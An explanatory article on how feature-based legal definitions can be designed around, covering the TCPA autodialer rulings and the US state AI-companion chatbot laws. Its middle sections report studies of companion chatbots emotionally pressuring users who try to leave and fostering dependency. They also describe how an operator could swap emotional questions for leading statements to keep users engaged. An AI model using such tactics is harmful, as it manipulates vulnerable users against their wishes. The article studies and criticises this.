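# Feature-based legal definitions of AI products and how designers avoid them

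## What a feature-based definition is and why designers can avoid it

Legislators often use a feature-based definition to specify which products a law covers. Such a definition covers a product because it has functions or technical properties listed in the law. For example, the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", which it defines by what the equipment can do with telephone numbers. Lawmakers have also used feature-based definitions for chatbots, social media feeds, hiring software, AI models, computer chips and short-term loans.

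If drafters join the features on such a list with "and", they write a conjunctive test, which a product meets only if it has every feature. If they use "or", they write a disjunctive test, which a product meets if it has any one of them. This choice largely determines how easily a designer can avoid the definition. A design-around is a lawful product change that a designer makes so that a legal definition no longer applies. The exit cost is the smallest loss a designer must accept to make such a change, whether that is extra engineering work, lost sales or a duller product.

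Some listed features cause the harm that worried the legislature. Others are proxy features, which tend to accompany the harm without causing it. A designer can remove a proxy feature without reducing the harm.

### Evasion, avoidance and compliance

If a law bans toys with red lead paint, a manufacturer who keeps selling them under false labels is evading the law. One who switches to yellow lead paint has designed around it, and the toys are now lawful but as poisonous as before. If the law instead bans toys with any lead paint, a manufacturer can comply by switching to lead-free paint, which is what the legislature wanted. Both changes of paint take the toy outside the law by removing a listed feature, but they differ in how much of the harm they remove.

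Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the existing legal term "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They count a move as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent and makes economic sense for the firm. Their paper is about the EU AI Act, but they take their precedents from other areas of regulation. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, they report, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to breed crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Chrysler designed a 2001 model to be classed among "light trucks", which faced less burdensome US environmental rules than passenger cars. Firms try to escape regulation because compliance is expensive, and they try to do it lawfully because the penalties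 for breach are heavy.

Intent is an unreliable criterion here because legislators vote for the same text for different reasons. Yew and colleagues write only that the seed producers "perhaps" acted against the regulation's intent. How much of the harm remains after a product change can also be hard to measure, but it is at least a fact about the product.

### The exit-cost model

Suppose that complying with a law would cost a designer D, and that dropping listed feature number i would cost cᵢ. Under a conjunctive test the designer has to drop only one feature and will pick the cheapest:

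exit cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Each condition that drafters add puts one more number into the set from which the designer takes the minimum. The minimum of a longer list is never higher than the minimum of the shorter list inside it. So an added condition, however sensible it looks as a description of the product, can only lower the exit cost or leave it unchanged. Under a disjunctive test every listed feature has to go:

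exit cost = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here each addition either raises the exit cost or doesn't change it. In both cases, the designer exits if the exit cost is below D and complies otherwise.

Suppose the legal duties cost 10. Feature A costs 8 to drop and accounts for 20% of the harm, feature B costs 1 to drop and accounts for 10%, and feature C costs 6 to drop and accounts for 70%.

| Definition | Cheapest exit | Exit cost | Designer's choice | Harm that remains |
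|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | drop C | 6 | leave | 30% |
| A and B and C | drop B | 1 | leave | 90% |
| A and (B or C) | drop B and C | 7 | leave | 20% |
| A or B or C | drop all three | 15 | comply | whatever the duties fail to prevent |

If "and" joins all three features, the designer drops B, which saves 9 and leaves 90% of the harm in the product. A legislature that began with "A and C" and then added B, perhaps to spare some harmless product, would cut the exit cost from 6 to 1 and triple the remaining harm. If "or" joins all three, leaving the definition costs more than complying, so the designer carries out the duties. The designer would leave if the duties cost 16 instead of 10, but only by dropping A, B and C, which would remove all the harm in the example.

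A definition that uses "or" also covers every product that has B alone, even though B carries only a tenth of the harm. This is usually why drafters choose "and".

A carve-out exempts a class of products that would otherwise meet a definition. This adds a condition, since the law then covers only products that have the listed features and fall outside the exempt class. If qualifying for the exemption costs less than removing any listed feature, it is the cheapest way for a designer to avoid the definition.

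The example assumes that costs and harms are additive, that the list stays fixed and that enforcement is certain. None of these assumptions is reliable in practice.

Removing two features together can cost more or less than the sum of their separate costs. If A and C run on the same component, removing it might cost 8 instead of 14. Avoiding the "or" test then costs 9, and the designer chooses to avoid it. If A and C are substitutes, so that customers tolerate losing either one but not both, avoiding the test costs more than 15. The conjunctive test isn't affected, because the designer drops only one feature to avoid it.

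Features can also interact in causing harm. If the harm arises only when A, B and C work together, removing B ends it, and a conjunctive test describes the danger correctly. If the other features make up for the missing one, more than 90% of the harm remains.

Some laws also have a residual clause, a closing provision that lets a regulator or court add products or features the list did not name. A designer who expects such an addition will sacrifice less to avoid the definition, because the escape would be temporary. A listed feature that was central to the product when the legislature voted may also become obsolete as technology changes, and designers can then drop it without making the product worse.

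When enforcement is uncertain, a designer can also consider breaking the law. If the fine is 40 and the chance of being caught is one in ten, breaking the law costs 4 on average. That is less than complying, which costs 10, or leaving the "or" test, which costs 15, but more than leaving the "and" test, which costs 1. Uncertainty can also deter avoidance. If the designer sees a one-in-four chance that a court will treat the changed product as covered and that the same fine of 40 will follow, the expected cost of leaving the "and" test rises from 1 to 11, and complying becomes the better choice. An anti-avoidance rule, under which courts or agencies disregard arrangements made mainly to escape a law's coverage, raises that chance.

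### How a court reads the list: *Facebook v. Duguid*

Facebook texted Noah Duguid warnings that someone was trying to log in to his account from an unknown browser, although he had no Facebook account. He could not get the messages to stop, so he sued under the 1991 Act, which makes it unlawful to call or text cell phones with an autodialer unless the recipient has consented.

Congress defined an autodialer as equipment with the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called ..." and "to dial such numbers". Such a generator makes up telephone numbers, either at random or by counting upwards. Facebook's system took its numbers from a database.

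The dispute was over which verbs the generator phrase modified. Duguid read it as modifying only "produce", so the definition covered equipment that merely stored numbers and dialed them. Facebook read it as modifying "store" as well. The definition is much harder to avoid under Duguid's reading, because a mass texter would have to stop keeping a list of the people it texts, which would end the business. Under Facebook's reading, it only has to avoid using a generator, which a company that already has its customers' numbers doesn't need.

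The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Duguid, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment without dissent on April 1, 2021, in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for eight justices, relied on the comma before the phrase and on the convention that a modifier at the end of a series normally applies to the whole series. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but objected to treating such conventions as rules. The Court also considered the harms Congress was concerned about in 1991: machines that dialed random numbers reached emergency lines, and machines that dialed in sequence could tie up all of a business's lines at once. In the Court's view, Duguid's reading went far beyond those problems and would have covered "virtually all modern cell phones", which can store numbers and dial them.

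Duguid had warned that the number generator was a "senescent technology" that would soon be out of date. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that this might be true, but that it could not rewrite the Act to update it.

Facebook's login alerts were a security feature that worked from stored numbers, not an attempt to avoid the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. But any telemarketer who read the opinion knew to leave out the random or sequential number generator. The day after the decision, Shanor wrote in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that the Act no longer reached predictive dialing, the now dominant technology for calling targeted customers, as long as the caller used no artificial or prerecorded voice.

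The ban covers calls made with an autodialer or with an artificial or prerecorded voice. A telemarketer who stops using a number generator but plays a recording is therefore still covered. A text message has no voice, so whether the ban covers it depends entirely on the definition of an autodialer.

### What followed

Lower courts applied the ruling quickly. The law firm Mintz (2022) reported that the Ninth Circuit in January 2022 and the Eighth Circuit in March both held that equipment that only stores and dials numbers falls outside the definition.

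A harder case came in November of that year. David Borden had asked for life insurance quotes on a website and afterwards received marketing texts from a company called eFinancial. He alleged that eFinancial used a sequential number generator to pick the order in which it texted the people on its stored list. A footnote in *Duguid* gave him some support, because the Supreme Court had mentioned an autodialer that uses a generator to order numbers from a "preproduced list". The Ninth Circuit rejected his argument in *Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* (2022). It held that an autodialer has to generate the telephone numbers it dials, and found that the lists in the footnote were themselves made up of randomly or sequentially generated telephone numbers. A month later, another panel followed *Borden* in *Colin Brickman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), which raised the same issue. A mass texter can therefore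 keep a number generator in its software, as long as it doesn't generate the telephone numbers.

Whether any of this counts as a failure depends on which harm the Act is meant to prevent. If the harm is blocked emergency lines, the generator is a large part of the cause, and a company that does without it removes the danger. The judges in *Borden* noted that police and fire departments would presumably not appear on a list of customer-supplied numbers. If the harm is a stream of unwanted messages, the generator is only a proxy feature, because a text sent from a stored list is as unwelcome as one sent to a random number. Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which implements the Act, took this broader view. In the FCC's December 2023 letters to senators, she wrote that senders of junk calls could now escape the law by working from lists without random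 number generation, and asked Congress to fix the definition.

The evidence that the harm persisted is only suggestive. The FCC still receives more complaints about illegal robocalls than about anything else, according to a draft order in its *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, in *Mullin, Durbin, Schakowsky, Introduce Bicameral Bill to Crack Down on Illegal Robocalls* (2026), put Americans' losses to phone scams in 2025 at more than $1.1 billion. But neither figure separates calls that escaped the law through the autodialer definition from calls that were illegal all along, and a fraudster who ignores the law doesn't need to design around it. Other protections also remained. In the same month as the letters, the FCC made clear that the national do-not-call registry applies to text messages.

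Members of Congress have tried several times to repair the definition. A July 2022 bill would have revised it, and a January 2024 bill would have dropped the word "autodialer" altogether. According to Venable's *New Bill to Modernize the TCPA Would Significantly Expand Potential Liability*, the 2024 bill would have covered calls and texts to either stored or generated numbers. Mac Murray & Shuster, another law firm, predicted lengthy disputes over what counted as "substantial" human intervention in the dialing. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting American Consumers from Robocalls Act* (2026), an April 2026 bill, would add the words "or a list of telephone numbers" after the generator phrase, which would close the *Duguid* exit. It would also require that the equipment dial "successively without human intervention". Under that text, the cheapest exit may be to pay an employee to press a key before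 each message.

Goodwin's *Consumer Financial Services* (2026) reports little interest in Congress or at the FCC during 2025 in widening the Act. The Supreme Court also held that year, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that the FCC's interpretations of the Act do not bind lower courts, so the agency cannot count on fixing the definition by reinterpreting it.

Florida instead narrowed its definition by changing one word. Its telephone solicitation law had covered sales calls made with an automated system for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. Burr & Forman report that an onslaught of individual and class actions followed after the state began letting recipients sue in July 2021. The Florida Legislature changed the phrase to "selection and dialing" in *An act relating to telephone solicitation* (2023). On the plain wording, the old definition covered a seller whose staff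 choose the numbers and whose software dials them, but the new one does not. Mondaq called the new scope significantly narrower.

### Rules, standards and the case for features

Legal scholars usually treat this as part of the choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate question, since a rule can be crude or very detailed. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow analyzes both timing and complexity by the effort needed to formulate a legal command and to apply it. A rule takes work at the start, but everyone who later has to follow it benefits from that work, so rules suit conduct that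 happens often.

A feature list is a rule in this sense, and designers can avoid it because they can see the line before they build the product. Under a standard, or under an outcome-based rule that applies when the harm occurs, whatever the product's features, they have to guess where a court will draw the line. However, *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) finds that when only the firm knows what compliance would cost it, standards allow strategic behavior that rules do not.

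Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that there is a right definition of robots or AI. They point to a California law on social media bots so broad that it might cover an ordinary phone, a worry similar to the Supreme Court's in *Duguid*. They advise regulating behavior rather than things, or "verbs, not nouns". Where the law must distinguish robots from other entities, they would have courts decide case by case, guided by six functional criteria. If a fixed definition is unavoidable, they want it to be short-lived and written by regulators rather than legislators.

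Definitions built from verbs can still be avoidable. Congress and Florida both wrote avoidable ones using "store", "produce", "dial" and "select". A rule on the conduct that bothered people, such as sending bulk messages without consent, would have made the difference in *Duguid* if it applied regardless of the equipment used.

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that a legal definition should not cover cases that need no regulation or miss cases that do. It should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. Existing definitions of AI do badly on the most important of these requirements. Many would cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. They are also vague, because they compare machines with human intelligence, itself a disputed idea, or replace "intelligence" with an equally vague word such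 as "goal". Schuett would drop the term AI from the scope of regulation and start from the risks, defining what the law covers by certain technical approaches, applications and capabilities. Examples are reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), facial recognition and the ability to act physically on the surroundings.

Those are also features, so the question of exit cost applies to them too. Schuett's six requirements don't include it. They cover whether a definition fits the products that need regulation and whether it will survive technical progress, but not whether it will fit the products that firms build in response to it. A definition could therefore meet all six requirements on the day it takes effect and still have an exit cost of 1.

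The same requirements also supply most of the case for defining products by their features. People should be able to find out what the law demands of them before they act. EU law calls this the principle of legal certainty, and in the United States a statute can be void for vagueness if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Listing a feature gives people that notice. It also makes enforcement easier, because an official or a judge can inspect the product without first proving that it hurt anyone and why. In *Borden* the courts dismissed the claim on the pleadings, with no trial and no ruling on whether Borden had consented to the texts. Borden lost, but an equally clear definition with a better-chosen feature would have been just as quick to apply against the company.

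Predictable scope also protects people whom the legislature never meant to reach. The Act carries penalties of up to $1,500 per call, and the Supreme Court feared that Duguid's reading could make ordinary cell phone owners liable for using speed dial or an automatic text reply. A court applying a standard would probably have found those owners not liable, but only after a lawsuit.

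## New York's three-part definition of an AI companion

On November 5, 2025, New York became the first US state to regulate AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). The rules, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, apply only to products that meet every part of the law's three-part definition. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) describes an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user", which can be romantic, intimate or platonic. The system must retain information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged, ask "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct reply, and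 sustain an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Article 47 exempts systems that a business uses solely for customer service, systems that it uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

### Duties and penalties

AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) reproduces the operator's duties in full. The operator must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and for referring the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The operator must also tell users they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations and impose penalties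 of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund. Users have no right to sue under the article.

A hotline message and a periodic notice cost little to build, and a company with users in California needs similar features anyway under that state's SB 243, which defines companions differently. Redesigning a product to fall outside New York's definition is therefore worthwhile only if the redesign costs almost nothing. Compliance does have some commercial cost. The notice interrupts the impression of talking to a person, which is what a companion app sells, and an operator with a poor crisis protocol risks daily penalties.

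### Leaving out the emotional questions

A developer can avoid the definition with little effort by having the chatbot stop asking emotional questions. Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, pointed this out to Washington State legislators in January 2026, when they were considering a bill with almost the same wording. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, he wrote that the chatbot could make leading statements instead, or say that it would like to ask something but isn't sure the user wants to hear it. If the user tells it to go ahead, the question is arguably a direct response to a prompt. Pincus added that the AI experts he had talked to all expected unscrupulous operators to use leading statements. He made the same argument about the Senate version of the bill in *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony*.

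Suppose a chatbot remembers that a user's father is in the hospital. When she next logs on, it writes that it has been thinking about her dad. She will probably answer, and if she writes that she is frightened, the chatbot can ask about her fear in response to something she raised. It has then remembered her and talked intimately with her without asking an unprompted emotional question. An operator could mostly produce this behavior by adding a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and could add a filter that rewrites stray questions.

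A designer probably can't avoid the definition by having users tick a box at sign-up that invites the chatbot to ask about their feelings. The definition covers questions that are "unprompted or unsolicited", and a question the user agreed to months ago may be solicited but is still unprompted when the chatbot asks it.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) bears on whether a chatbot that stopped asking questions would still keep users talking. The researchers tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, sending a farewell after four exchanges, 200 times per app, and two of the researchers classified the replies. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never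 did so. The researchers identified six manipulative tactics but defined only one by its use of questions, and it accounted for about a fifth of the manipulative replies.

An experiment then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 US adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Participants could then leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

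| Reply to the goodbye | Wording | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | statement | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | statement | 97.8 | 3.60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | statement | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | mostly questions | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | question, then statement | 43.1 | 0.98 |
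| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | mostly statements | 41.7 | 0.93 |

The most effective reply was a hint that contained no question. Participants wrote back to find out what the chatbot was hinting at, and an operator could send such a hint at every goodbye without coming any closer to meeting New York's definition. The experiment shows that a chatbot can be very effective at keeping people in a conversation without asking a question, but it can't isolate the effect of asking one because the replies differed in content as well as grammar.

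The harm it measured was also fairly mild. Participants had used the chatbot for 15 minutes and stayed about a minute longer. But enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In about three quarters of 250 conversations where participants kept typing after the manipulative reply, they repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app, and needy or coercive language had the largest effect. An operator that replaces pleading questions with teasing statements might therefore not lose any business.

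### Leaving out memory or personal dialogue

A chatbot can delay a goodbye within one conversation, but attachment takes longer to develop. The best evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants were asked to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how warm or cold the chatbot's style was, by adjusting the model's internal activations; the topics, which were either emotional and personal or debates about British policy; and whether the model could access earlier chats. The topics and access to earlier chats correspond fairly closely to New York's conditions on personal dialogue and memory.

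Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It moved them only about 3 points on a 100-point scale towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, and made it seem slightly more conscious. People did notice the feature. Those whose chatbot had memory rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the rest. Among people whose chatbot could not recall their chats, a warm style also made it seem more personalized.

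On these figures, an operator could delete the memory feature, fall outside the definition and keep nearly all of the product's appeal and effect on attachment. But four weeks of short chats may understate how much memory matters. A person who has confided in the same companion for a year would presumably object if it forgot them overnight. De Freitas and colleagues mention that when the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reported something like grief. Dropping memory would probably hurt an established app more than a new one whose users never had it.

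An operator might be able to avoid the memory condition without deleting all its user records. The condition covers information retained to personalize the conversation and encourage further engagement, so records kept only for billing or safety reviews would not meet it.

Removing personal dialogue, by contrast, would remove much of the harm. Compared with people who discussed policy, those who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the chatbot, 6.7 points higher on willingness to disclose personal information, and 7.5 points higher on interest in seeking AI companionship in the future. Their emotional health was slightly worse at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations, though this may be more because discussing policy helped than because discussing emotional topics did harm.

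Few companion apps would avoid the definition this way, because people don't download them to discuss politics. This is true even though participants, averaged over the month, did not find emotional conversations more engaging than political ones. Operators of role-play apps might argue, as other companion operators can't, that when the user and the chatbot act out a story, their dialogue concerns the characters and not matters personal to the user, although the user can still become attached to the character.

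The chatbot's warmth, which is not among New York's three listed behaviors, had the largest effect on several measures. Kirk and colleagues defined a relationship-seeking style by traits such as humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. Compared with a cold style, it raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 points, the sense of being understood by 10.3 and the tendency to see the AI as a friend by 14.5. The effect peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest version of the chatbot produced less attachment.

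The trial also found that some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a signal of dependency. A warm style combined with emotional topics produced one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people exposed. But warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health over the four weeks.

A warm chatbot may well ask more questions about feelings, so some of the effect of warmth could come from the questions. Neither study varied unprompted emotional questions separately. These questions may be only a proxy feature, but nobody has yet tested that directly.

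### The assistant carve-out

The operator of a general-purpose assistant can also avoid the definition by arguing that its product is "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and can cite its own advertising as evidence. If a court agrees, the assistant is exempt even if it remembers the user, asks about her feelings and talks with her every night. A third of the participants in the British trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Of those, 68% had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used one designed for companionship.

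Such a company gives up almost nothing by using the exclusion, since it was already selling a work tool. Replika, which advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares", would have to abandon that pitch. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) describes a related problem with such exclusions. Chatbots often serve several purposes at once, and many bills don't make clear when a customer service or research tool has become a general conversational partner.

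### Would the exit hold up in court?

All of this assumes that a product must show all three behaviors. That is the natural reading of "and", but New York's wording could be slightly more explicit. A California bill, AB 1064, listed the same behaviors after the phrase "by doing all of the following", according to slides from WaTech (2025), Washington's state technology agency. A lawyer for New York could argue that without the word "all", the list only illustrates how companions simulate a relationship. The argument is weak, because drafters who want an illustrative list usually write "including".

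The word "designed" gives the attorney general a stronger argument, because a court could consider the whole product, including its marketing, its training and the instructions given to the model, and not only a sample of conversations. If internal documents showed that the operator wanted the chatbot to draw out users' feelings, a court might treat leading statements such as "Tell me how you feel" as questions, since they ask for the same thing. The law's stated aim would support this reading. Pluribus News quoted Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, as saying that the rules would protect vulnerable users from "the risks of digital companionship".

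The same word can also help the operator. The definition covers a system designed to simulate a relationship by asking emotional questions, and a company that instructed its model never to ask them has good evidence that it designed something else. A remark such as "I've been thinking about your dad" is also hard to call a question in any ordinary sense. The operator could add that the legislature knows how to cover statements, because New York's separate 2026 law on chatbot features unsafe for minors, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), bans unprompted "emotion-based questions or content". *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the governor signed it in October. Later wording is only weak evidence of what an earlier legislature meant, but a court worried about fair notice may hesitate to impose a penalty of $15,000 a day for a product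 the text doesn't cover.

The operator also can't prove that a generative model will never produce an emotional question, because the same prompt can lead to different replies and users take conversations in directions no tester anticipated. If a company runs 10,000 representative test conversations and finds no such question, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000 conversations. On a service with a million conversations a day, up to 300 a day could still include an emotional question.

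The operator may not need such proof, because in a civil suit the attorney general would normally have to show that the product meets the definition. A few transcripts might not be enough to show that the company designed the product to ask such questions. Article 47 sets no number or frequency of questions that makes a chatbot a companion. If the questions kept appearing and the company knew about them, its claim about the design would be harder to believe.

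The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argues that chatbot rules should rest on objective, testable requirements tied to concrete product features. Memory comes close to meeting that standard, since an inspector can tell the chatbot something one day and see whether it comes up the next. The term "emotion-based" does not, because reasonable people could disagree about whether "How was your day?" counts as an emotion-based question.

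### No known enforcement

In November 2025 Attorney General Letitia James said she wouldn't hesitate to hold companies accountable for "unsafe AI products", WSHU (2025) reported. She does not appear to have brought a case under Article 47 since then. Her closest action was in October 2026, when she and other attorneys general asked a bankruptcy court to attach child-safety and privacy conditions to any sale of Character.AI, a large companion chatbot company, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). They were concerned that a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings.

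Neither Pincus nor Morrison Foerster names an operator that has changed its product to avoid the definition or claimed to fall outside it. The idea that operators would redesign products to avoid it is so far an inference from the law's text. One reason for the lack of examples may be that complying costs little. Such a change would also be hard to detect from outside, because a companion that stopped opening with questions would look like one that had received a routine style update.

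### The states that copied the definition

New York's wording spread quickly. By early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. In February, Gluck and Fryc (2026) sorted the bills by type of definition in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*. They found the New York form in bills from Virginia, Tennessee, Washington, Michigan and New Mexico, as well as in California's AB 1064.

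Only the Virginia and Tennessee bills left out "emotion-based", so unprompted questions on any topic meet that condition. This makes the definition harder to avoid, because a chatbot that can't open with "What shall we talk about?" is a more awkward product than one that only avoids asking about feelings. A designer could still avoid it by replacing every question with a statement.

Oregon also adopted the New York form. The bill as introduced, the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546*, joined a list of features with "or". The version that passed in March 2026, *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), joins New York's three behaviors with "and". The product's questions need only "suggest or concern emotional topics", a somewhat broader phrase than New York's, but the product must still ask questions to meet the definition.

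Operators have more reason to avoid the definition in Oregon, where the duties are heavier. An operator that has reason to believe a user is a minor must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from simulating emotional dependence and from responding with loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. Users who suffer an injury can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, as Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains. These duties apply only to products that meet the definition, so if a court reads the definition literally, a chatbot that never asks an unprompted emotional question could still tell a 14-year-old that it will be lonely without her. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

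Washington considered New York's definition but did not enact it. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) listed the same three behaviors, including asking "personal or emotion-based questions", and the first substitute bill, *SHB 2225*, kept them. The legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) replaced the list with a test of whether the system gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill on March 24, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Pincus had asked legislators to widen or delete the question condition, but it is unclear whether his objection influenced them.

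Washington's definition no longer mentions questions, so a designer can't avoid it by rephrasing them. But it may cover many more products. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* warns that a company that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty could easily end up operating a regulated companion.

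## Chatbot laws that define companions by capability, intent or banned features

Washington's final definition depends on whether a chatbot can sustain a relationship, and closely resembles the one California enacted in 2025. Gluck and Fryc classify California's as a definition by capability and the one in New York's 2025 law as a definition by behavior. They name a third group, definitions by intent, after the GUARD Act, a federal bill. A 2026 New York law instead covers almost any chatbot and bans particular features for minors. A chatbot that stops asking emotional questions may fall outside New York's 2025 law, but not outside California's law, the GUARD Act or New York's 2026 law.

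### California's capability test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They also need a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring at-risk users to a crisis service. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

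A chatbot's capabilities are harder to remove than its specific behaviors. If a company instructs its chatbot never to ask about feelings or call itself a friend, a lonely user can still describe her day and get a sympathetic reply, because the skill that lets the chatbot discuss a delayed parcel tactfully also lets it comfort her. The company could argue that the law applies to the whole system, including its filters, and that a system that blocks every sympathetic reply can't meet anyone's social needs. That may well be right, but few people would pay for a companion with such a filter.

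Deleting the chatbot's memory may be an easier way to avoid the definition. In *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, the law firm Perkins Coie reads the definition as excluding chatbots that do not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. On that reading, an operator could avoid the law by wiping each conversation when it ends. Users might still become attached, since the British trial of companion-style chatbots found that memory made little difference to attachment. But the statute introduces the two features with "including by", which usually means they are examples rather than requirements. A court could therefore find that a chatbot with no memory but a constant personality still meets social needs, especially if its users remind it who they are.

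The capability test also covers general assistants. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, says that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots because they speak in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it, unless an exemption applies. A company therefore can't avoid the law just by advertising its assistant as a work tool, as it might in New York.

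This breadth may be less excessive than it looks. In the British trial, about two thirds of the people who had used AI for companionship had used a general-purpose system. The committee staff list four self-harm cases involving teenagers and young adults, of which three concern ChatGPT and one concerns a companion app. These are allegations from lawsuits, but they give no reason to think that assistants are safer than companion apps.

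The test reaches some products that seem harmless. In *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter (2025) imagine a hotel's virtual concierge that remembers returning guests, asks about their earlier stays and chats with them pleasantly. They think the law might cover it, along with shopping assistants, banks' financial wellness bots and "study buddy" programs.

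### Fitting a product into an exemption

Because the capability is hard to remove, the better way to avoid SB 243 is to qualify for one of its three exceptions. One covers bots "used only" for customer service, business operations, technical help and a few similar purposes. VonCannon and colleagues advise companies to consider limiting what their chatbots can do or documenting that the primary purpose is customer service or technical support. Documentation is easy, but it probably isn't enough, because a bot with a primary purpose may have other uses too. A hotel's concierge bot that will also discuss a guest's divorce is not used only for customer service, even if the hotel has documented that as its primary purpose.

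Another carve-out covers video-game characters whose replies are limited to the game and who cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on unrelated topics. Most current companion apps would not meet these conditions. But a developer could sell a romance game in which the player wins a character's affection through conversation. Flirting, jealousy and declarations of love would then be related to the game, so the developer could block the forbidden subjects and still let players form an attachment to the character.

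The block on self-harm talk could even leave such a player worse off than the user of a regulated companion. If she tells the character she wants to die, it has to change the subject. SB 243 does not require the developer to refer her to a crisis line, though a responsible developer would.

The carve-out for voice devices is harder to use. It covers a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice assistant, but only if the device neither sustains a relationship nor produces replies likely to move the user emotionally. Because these conditions are joined by "and", a designer has to satisfy all of them to qualify. A talking toy that tells a child it missed her would not qualify.

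According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill added the game and speaker exemptions and replaced third-party audits with self-reporting, and some supporters then withdrew their backing.

### SB 1119 and the inherited definition

On September 10, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 as part of a package on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The enacted text takes its definition of a companion chatbot directly from SB 243 (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). It also keeps SB 243's exemptions, so the romance game would be exempt from the new duties too.

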